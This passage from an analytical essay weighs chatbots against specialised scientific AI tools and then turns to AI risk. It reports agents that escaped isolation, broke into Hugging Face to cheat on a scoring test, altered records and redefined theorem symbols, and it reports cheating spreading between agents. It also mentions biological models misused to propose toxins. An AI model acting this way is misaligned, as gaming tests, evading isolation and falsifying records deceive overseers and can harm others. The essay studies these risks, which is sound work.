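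AlphaFold was valuable largely because it replaced a slow experiment, whereas a chatbot that suggests more hypotheses gives biologists more to test. The spread of chatbots may therefore have made tools that replace experiments more valuable, just as some of the leading labs were moving people away from them. But specialised models also add to the backlog of experiments, because they propose drugs and materials faster than anyone can make them. GNoME, for example, identified 380,000 materials that are probably stable.

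### Mathematics

General-purpose models have come closest to replacing specialised ones in mathematics. In July 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and they scored 28 points out of 42. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later a version of Gemini, a general-purpose model, scored 35 on the new problems, working in ordinary English and within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The problems differ each year, but the general model had clearly caught up with the specialised systems.

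Research mathematics followed in 2026. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check.

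On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. To calculate either, one picks numbers so that each row and each column supplies exactly one, multiplies them together, repeats this for every possible choice, and combines the products. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. The subtractions allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

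Such checking helps explain why progress came first in mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) argues that a system can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions in mathematics and test each at almost no cost, while a test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A model can also learn from millions of cheap tests during training. Theoretical physics shares some of this advantage. According to OpenAI's *Science*, the company's GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea about the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, into a detailed proof.

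OpenAI's own test scores also differ by field. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, while the stronger Sol Pro solved 31.5% of the genomics problems in GeneBench-Pro. The gap is only weak evidence that the models are better at mathematics than at genomics, because GeneBench-Pro may be the harder test.

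Steering research toward general-purpose models seems to have done little harm to mathematics and may have helped it a great deal. But a proof about the permanent doesn't provide the cures, materials and sources of energy that Hassabis wanted.

### Proteins, molecules and weather

Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of a leading chatbot with AlphaFold on the same new proteins. A chatbot works mainly with text and code, while a protein structure is a list of positions for thousands of atoms. Companies give the chatbot access to a structure model instead. OpenAI lists Boltz, the open alternative to AlphaFold 3, among the tools that ChatGPT can use. In the 2024 round of CASP, the prediction contest that Moult co-founded, the leading entries for protein structure relied on AlphaFold or similar systems.

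In 2025 the non-profit lab FutureHouse released ether0, a chemistry model that answers questions about molecules by giving chemical structures. FutureHouse reported that ether0 beat human experts and the leading general-purpose models of the time at designing molecules. General-purpose models have improved since, so ether0 may have lost its lead. FutureHouse built ether0 by training a general-purpose language model from the French company Mistral on about 640,000 chemistry problems. A lab that improves general models may therefore be giving others a better starting point for specialised ones.

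In weather forecasting, specialised AI models usually compete with physics-based simulations run on supercomputers. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its simulation in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. Ars Technica reported that in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, the five-day forecasts from DeepMind's cyclone model were off by about 300 km on average, compared with about 670 km for the main American simulation. That simulation had a poor season, so the gap overstates DeepMind's usual advantage.

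These comparisons don't test chatbots, but Google's products suggest that a chatbot wouldn't forecast the weather well by itself. In November 2025 the company said it had used its specialised WeatherNext technology to improve the forecasts in Gemini. It would have had no need to do this if Gemini could already forecast well alone.

Specialised models can also be cheaper to use. A general-purpose model might one day predict protein structures as accurately as AlphaFold, but biologists often want millions of structures, and a small model built for the task can produce them far more cheaply. General models could therefore match specialised ones on accuracy and still not replace them.

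### An agent team that used AlphaFold

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, has built systems that combine general-purpose and specialised models. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, his team used one called the Virtual Lab to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, played several roles, including a lead scientist, an immunologist, a computational biologist and a critic.

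The agents first settled on a plan. They would modify four known nanobodies that bound to the original virus instead of inventing new ones. They then chose three existing programs and wrote the code to use them:

1. ESM, Meta's protein language model, scored possible changes to the amino acids by how natural the resulting protein looked.
2. A version of AlphaFold predicted how each altered nanobody would attach to the virus's spike protein.
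3. Rosetta, an older program based on physics, estimated how strongly the two would bind.

The agents combined the three scores, kept the best candidates and repeated the process to add further changes. Zou's team made 92 of the designs in the laboratory. More than 90% could be produced in soluble form, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding well to the original virus.

GPT-4o produced the plan and the code, and the specialised programs produced the numbers used to choose which designs to keep. The team did not make a second set of nanobodies without AlphaFold, so the study can't show how much each part contributed. People set the goal and did the experiments. Zou told Hall that automation is still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments, and work with animals is much harder to automate.

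The study is a good example of general models and specialised tools complementing each other, but it also shows a weakness in relying on this. Meta laid off the team behind ESM in 2023, and the agents could still use the model because Meta had released it openly. If nobody had built it, adding more agents would not have helped.

Other agents depend less on specialised predictors. Robin, also from FutureHouse, searches published research, proposes drugs and analyses the results of experiments that people carry out. It identified two promising drugs, according to Stuff. Robin is built on language models, but some specialisation still helped, as its literature-search agents did better than general-purpose language models. Its data-analysis agent was weaker on statistics and relied heavily on prompts from people.

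### General models that build scientific tools

Agents can also write scientific tools. Google's Empirical Research Assistance uses a general-purpose model to write a program for a scientific problem, scores the result, and has the model improve the most promising versions. In a 2025 paper, Google researchers reported that an early version produced 14 models that forecast US Covid-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also found 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public ranking.

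Each of those programs is a scientific tool, so a lab that works on general models may end up with more of them than a lab that builds each one by hand. But the method, like AlphaFold, needs plenty of data and a clear score to optimise. Covid-19 forecasting had both. In a field without them, an agent would face the same difficulty as a human team.

Agents also help maintain scientific software. Many programs that scientists rely on began as code that a small academic team wrote for one paper. In OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, published in July 2026, scientists describe using coding agents to modernise such software for genomics and other fields. Someone still has to look after the new version for years, and neither chatbot companies nor universities usually reward that work.

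None of this compensated for any delays to specialised tools in the first years after ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that AI had become a regular part of mathematical research only in the previous six months. If the move to chatbots delayed a useful protein or materials model in 2023, scientists went without it for years before agents could do much to make up for it.

### Whether AI narrows science

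More use of AI could also change which questions scientists ask. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

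Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. This is probably partly because productive, well-resourced scientists adopt new methods sooner. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but this can't remove every difference in ambition or funding.

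Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a model that places papers on similar subjects close together in an abstract space. They drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The pattern held in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with each other 22% less, which they take as a sign that AI work concentrates on popular problems and starts less new discussion.

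The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount, which AI papers would be unlikely to cause because they make up fewer than 1% of all papers.

The study also measures what happens when scientists use AI, not what AI labs choose to build. Most of the period it covers came before ChatGPT, and the most common methods included image-recognition networks and older statistical techniques, which scientists usually apply to one bounded task. So the result is at least as much a warning about scientific tools as about chatbots. James Evans, a co-author, told Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that he thinks AI draws scientists toward fields with large, well-organised datasets. AlphaFold needed such a dataset, and 20 more AlphaFolds would probably draw research toward the fields that already have one.

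Chatbots may have a similar effect. In *AI in Science*, nearly half of surveyed scientists thought AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, although most also said it had broadened research agendas in their field. Codreanu suggested to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that AI can have both effects because it brings in ideas from other disciplines but makes some projects much easier than others. The survey can't show whether chatbots or specialised models contribute more to this caution.

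### A tool for a few or an assistant for many

Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University, who also co-wrote the *Nature* study, sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their research. Few people raise their hands. He told Brown that when he asks instead whether they would like a junior PhD student, "maybe 80 to 90% say yes."

An assistant that can read, write and code has customers in every department, while a structure-prediction model has them in only a few, so a company that wanted to sell AI to scientists would probably build the assistant first, even if it had never sold a chatbot to the public.

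The number of users doesn't measure how much each of them gains. If 85% of scientists wanted an assistant and 5% needed a particular tool, the tool would have to help each user 17 times as much to do the same total good. That would be difficult for most software, but AlphaFold may well do it for a biologist who would otherwise spend months on a single structure, which a junior PhD student couldn't have worked out for her any sooner.

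## What the shift means for the risk from AI

The assistant that most of Xu's audiences wanted would read papers, write code and keep working while its owner slept. Researchers who fear losing control of AI most want to limit these abilities. If they are right, customers' preference for assistants over scientific tools is also making AI more dangerous.

### The case against general agents

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a runaway AI agent with a nuclear accident. An agent with the wrong objective might try to avoid the people containing it, whereas radioactive contamination spreads without trying to avoid cleanup. The agent might do this because almost any objective is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the agent off.

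Carlsmith's argument covers only AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, and classifying proteins takes neither planning nor any understanding of people. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He describes the estimate as subjective and highly unstable.

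The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a similar list. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants companies to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three. Under his proposal, governments would cap the computing power that anyone can use for AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while developers of more limited tools would be protected from that liability. In Acemoglu's terms, strict liability would make companies pay for an externality.

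*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can do a task without being told how, acts without a human in between, pursues a measurable objective, and plans far ahead. The harms the paper describes are more ordinary than Carlsmith's. A recommendation system that learns to keep people watching for months has an incentive to change what they like. A single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise rents across the United States.

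AlphaFold and recommendation systems are both narrow, so a bounded task doesn't guarantee safety. AlphaFold is safer mainly because it gives a biologist a protein structure and takes no further action.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and his colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Removing any one of these would prevent most such disasters. AlphaFold's intelligence covers only proteins. Scientist AI, the system they propose, would have the broad knowledge of a general-purpose model, but it would have no goals and could only answer questions with probabilities.

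Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, giving more weight to simple theories that fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives a new drug a 20% chance of damaging the liver while the other gives it no chance. Scientist AI would answer 10%. An ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and answer 20% or zero, with too much confidence in either case.

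Ordinary language models learn by imitating what people write, and Bengio thinks they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. In the newest version of Scientist AI, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), most training text would be labelled as something that somebody said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. Scientist AI would record the announcement and separately estimate whether the product is safe.

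Scientist AI would also get no reward for what its predictions cause, because it would learn only from a fixed set of data. By contrast, if a forecast of a bank run can start one, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to start bank runs.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in many answers that fit together. Such predictors are rare among possible predictors, and nothing in the training favours them. But the proof assumes much of what critics would question, including how rare dangerous predictors are. It also leaves out misuse and honest mistakes. The step that labels the training text has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet.

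Scientist AI could also check the actions of ordinary agents and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. But somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a person with a certain goal would do next, doing that and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it will take laws as well as technical safeguards. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, says Bengio now believes the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics have also warned that leading models are improving so fast that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

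| | AlphaFold | AlphaGo | Scientist AI, as planned | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has broad knowledge | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pursues a goal over many steps | no | yes | no | yes |
| Can act on other computer systems | no | no | no | yes |

A lab that moved its protein researchers to work on Scientist AI would give up a narrow tool for a general system, just as it would by moving them to work on a chatbot. Science might lose a useful tool, but by Bengio's argument the move would add very little danger. The loss to science and the added risk are therefore separate objections to chatbots.

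### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat.

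Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, 22% of the tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed with each other. Some agents tried to alter records of what they had done, though Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so they may have missed things.

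This is milder than the behaviour Carlsmith fears, because the agents acted to get a passing score, not to gain lasting power over people. But it supports his argument that an agent with a harmless-looking goal may do harmful things to reach it.

In a smaller incident two months earlier, an OpenAI agent being trained on a scientific task couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. AlphaFold also uses protein databases, but it stops with an error if one is missing.

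The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more similar incidents across the major AI companies. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent working on mathematics that found it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in a theorem. The system saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

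Narrow agents also cheat. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but kept circling to collect points. It could do no harm outside the game, but an agent that can write code and reach the internet can do harm in the real world.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads, using about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, including a faulty one that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. The table gives results for one OpenAI model.

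| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Catching a cheat therefore didn't stop other agents from copying it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

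However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Warnings from honest agents also cut cheating in the networks from 30% to 12%. So the danger depends a good deal on how companies train and supervise their agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that the agents that found the message board in July were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have spread methods of cheating more than willingness to cheat.

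These incidents are partly connected to what customers buy. OpenAI describes persistence as crucial for complex tasks, but it also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings. Businesses want agents that don't give up, so they are paying for a trait that made the July incident worse. But most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A lab that only wanted to automate its own research would probably have trained its agents to be persistent too.

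### Misuse of biological models

Building scientific tools instead of agents would not remove the risk of misuse. A model that helps drug developers avoid toxic molecules could also help someone find them. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that, as a test, they reversed the goal of one of their drug-discovery models. Within six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents.

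In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological AI tools and judged that 13 had a high potential for misuse. Eight of the 13 were fully open. An open scientific tool can be harder to control than ChatGPT, because a chatbot company can refuse a request or ban a user, but nobody can do that once people have downloaded a model.

The tools are also improving quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that AI could help design some toxins but could not design a new virus. By September, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford had used AI models of DNA to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses can't infect people, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the original training data.

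Turning a design into a weapon still requires someone to make the molecule or organism, which takes skill and equipment, and many DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past some of this screening. After its makers updated it, the screening software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

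Scientific tools can be dangerous, though not necessarily as dangerous as general agents. Misusing a biological model takes a person who wants to do harm and knows how to use the model. General agents can supply some of that knowledge, as the Virtual Lab's agents did for nanobody design. If agents and biological models complement each other in research, they probably do in misuse too.

The risk also varies between scientific tools. A weather model poses almost none, so the effect of the shift on risk depends on which tool a lab would have built instead of a chatbot.

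### Whether tools stay tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. Carlsmith quotes a later version, in which Gwern points out that people want to be at their destination rather than to have good directions from a map. A tool that waits for a human to approve each step is slow, so a company that removes the human will usually beat one that doesn't. Gwern also thinks agents learn better, since they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

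Chan and colleagues make a similar economic argument, that more agentic systems need less human labour and may find solutions people would have missed, as AlphaGo did against Lee Sedol.

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, argued the opposite in 2019. He proposed that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of the services would help build new ones. Together they could do almost anything people wanted, without any single agent pursuing its own long-term goals.

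Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants to automate its chief executive's planning. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four is an agent or is trying to run the company, but together they plan and pursue profit, so the combined system may be an agent. Dividing the work gives people more places to check what is happening, but competing companies may remove those checks to save time.

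Gwern's prediction has held up well in coding and office work, where companies turned language models into agents within a few years of ChatGPT's release. It has held up less well for scientific tools. AlphaFold still doesn't plan and would gain little from planning, which fits Carlsmith's point that many useful tasks may not need it. But agents now run tools like AlphaFold, so the whole system may not be bounded even when the tool is.

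If Gwern is right, the shift toward agency would have come even without chatbots, because a lab that had built a capable general-purpose model for its own research would have had the same reasons to let it act. Hassabis's preferred route also ended in AGI, so it would only have postponed this problem.

### What public release contributes

Hassabis's argument that millions of users find faults that labs miss has some support. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it flattered them. However, the attempt to please users had probably helped to create the fault, since OpenAI later said that one likely cause was training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

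Release also helps independent researchers. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, could run his experiments on six commercial models because companies sell access to them. A secret project of the kind Hassabis describes would have given outsiders much less to study. Studying these systems is expensive. METR estimates its investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Having customers also gives a company a reason to build safeguards. After the July incident, OpenAI found that running the models with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems. But OpenAI had run the test that led to the incident without those safeguards. No customer had used the model responsible for most of the attack, so public use could not have exposed its faults. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the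 break-in ended.

Chatbot revenue pays for both safety research and more powerful models. If a lab keeps spending 5% of its budget on safety while the budget grows tenfold, it spends ten times as much on safety and on everything else. The extra money makes AI safer only if safety research keeps up with the problems that the new models create. The July incident suggests that OpenAI's safety research had not kept up.

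### Putting the harm into Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu's formula shows how far an unpriced harm should change the direction of research. If markups are equal and scientific tools cause no unpriced harm, it becomes

best ratio ÷ market ratio = (1 − τ)<sup>σ/(1−δσ)</sup>

where τ is the harm that agents do to others per dollar of output. The exponent is about 2.8 with Acemoglu's automation estimates and 1.2 with his health estimates.

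| Unpriced harm from agents | Automation estimates | Health estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per dollar (τ = 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 50 cents per dollar (τ = 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.44 |

With a harm of 10 cents and the automation estimates, agents' lead over scientific tools should be only three quarters of what the market produces. The correction is larger with these estimates, where research responds more strongly to profits.

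Harm from scientific tools reduces the correction. If both technologies did 10 cents of harm per dollar, the result would be 1. If the tools were biological models that did 20 cents of harm per dollar and agents did 10 cents, the result would be about 1.4, and society would want more agent research relative to tools than the market provides.

This works fairly well for frequent harms, such as bad advice or lost wages, which economists can measure and average, but badly for a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose agents produce $1 trillion of output a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or about ten years of world output.

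| Chance of catastrophe each year | Expected harm per dollar | Best ratio ÷ market ratio (automation estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.997 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 cents | 0.75 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 cents | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 | 0 |

The formula's answer ranges from leaving the market alone to ending all research on agents, depending on the probability of catastrophe, and nobody can measure that probability well enough to choose between them. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is high enough to make the answer zero, meaning no research on agents, even before counting the permanence of the catastrophe he describes. If the chance is one in a million, the answer is close to 1, which would leave the market almost unchanged.

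The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to output. That is reasonable for pollution, but the risk of losing control of AI probably depends more on the most capable or least supervised agents than on total output. One prototype inside a lab might add far more to that risk than thousands of agents that book restaurants.

Bengio and colleagues respond to the uncertainty with the precautionary principle. They argue that when a disaster would be extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, developers should evaluate the risk carefully before taking it. Developers can apply this principle without choosing a probability, but it doesn't specify how much benefit to give up. If advanced AI would lead to cures, delaying it by ten years would also result in deaths.

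### Direction and speed

The formula compares agents with scientific tools but sets no target for how fast either should advance. A government could halve the ratio by making scientific tools twice as advanced while agents improved as before. This would benefit science but leave the agents just as dangerous.

Chatbots may have increased the risk by changing the mix of AI research or by making the whole field grow faster. Suppose the field spends 100 units a year, half of them on agents, and after a boom it spends 1,000, with 90% on agents. Spending on agents rises from 50 to 900, or 18-fold. With the same mix as before, it would still have risen to 500, or tenfold. The change in mix multiplies it by a further 1.8, so most of the increase in this example comes from the field's growth.

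The real numbers are unknown, but the growth in papers on other AI topics suggests that the boom was not just a transfer from one kind of research to another. If the boom came mostly from overall growth in research, someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI should care more about the pace of research than about how many people left protein projects.

The two problems also need different policies. Subsidies for scientific tools would change the direction of research, but they would do little to slow the development of agents unless they drew away scarce chips or researchers. Aguirre's proposed limits on computing power would slow the development of the largest AI systems, possibly including some scientific ones. His proposed liability rules would mainly affect direction, by making systems with dangerous combinations of abilities more expensive to build than limited tools.

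Hassabis regrets both the direction and the speed of AI research. His preferred route would have taken a decade or two longer, giving safety researchers more time but weaker models to study for much of it. If the weaker models had halved their productivity, a ten-year delay would still have given them the equivalent of five more years of research.
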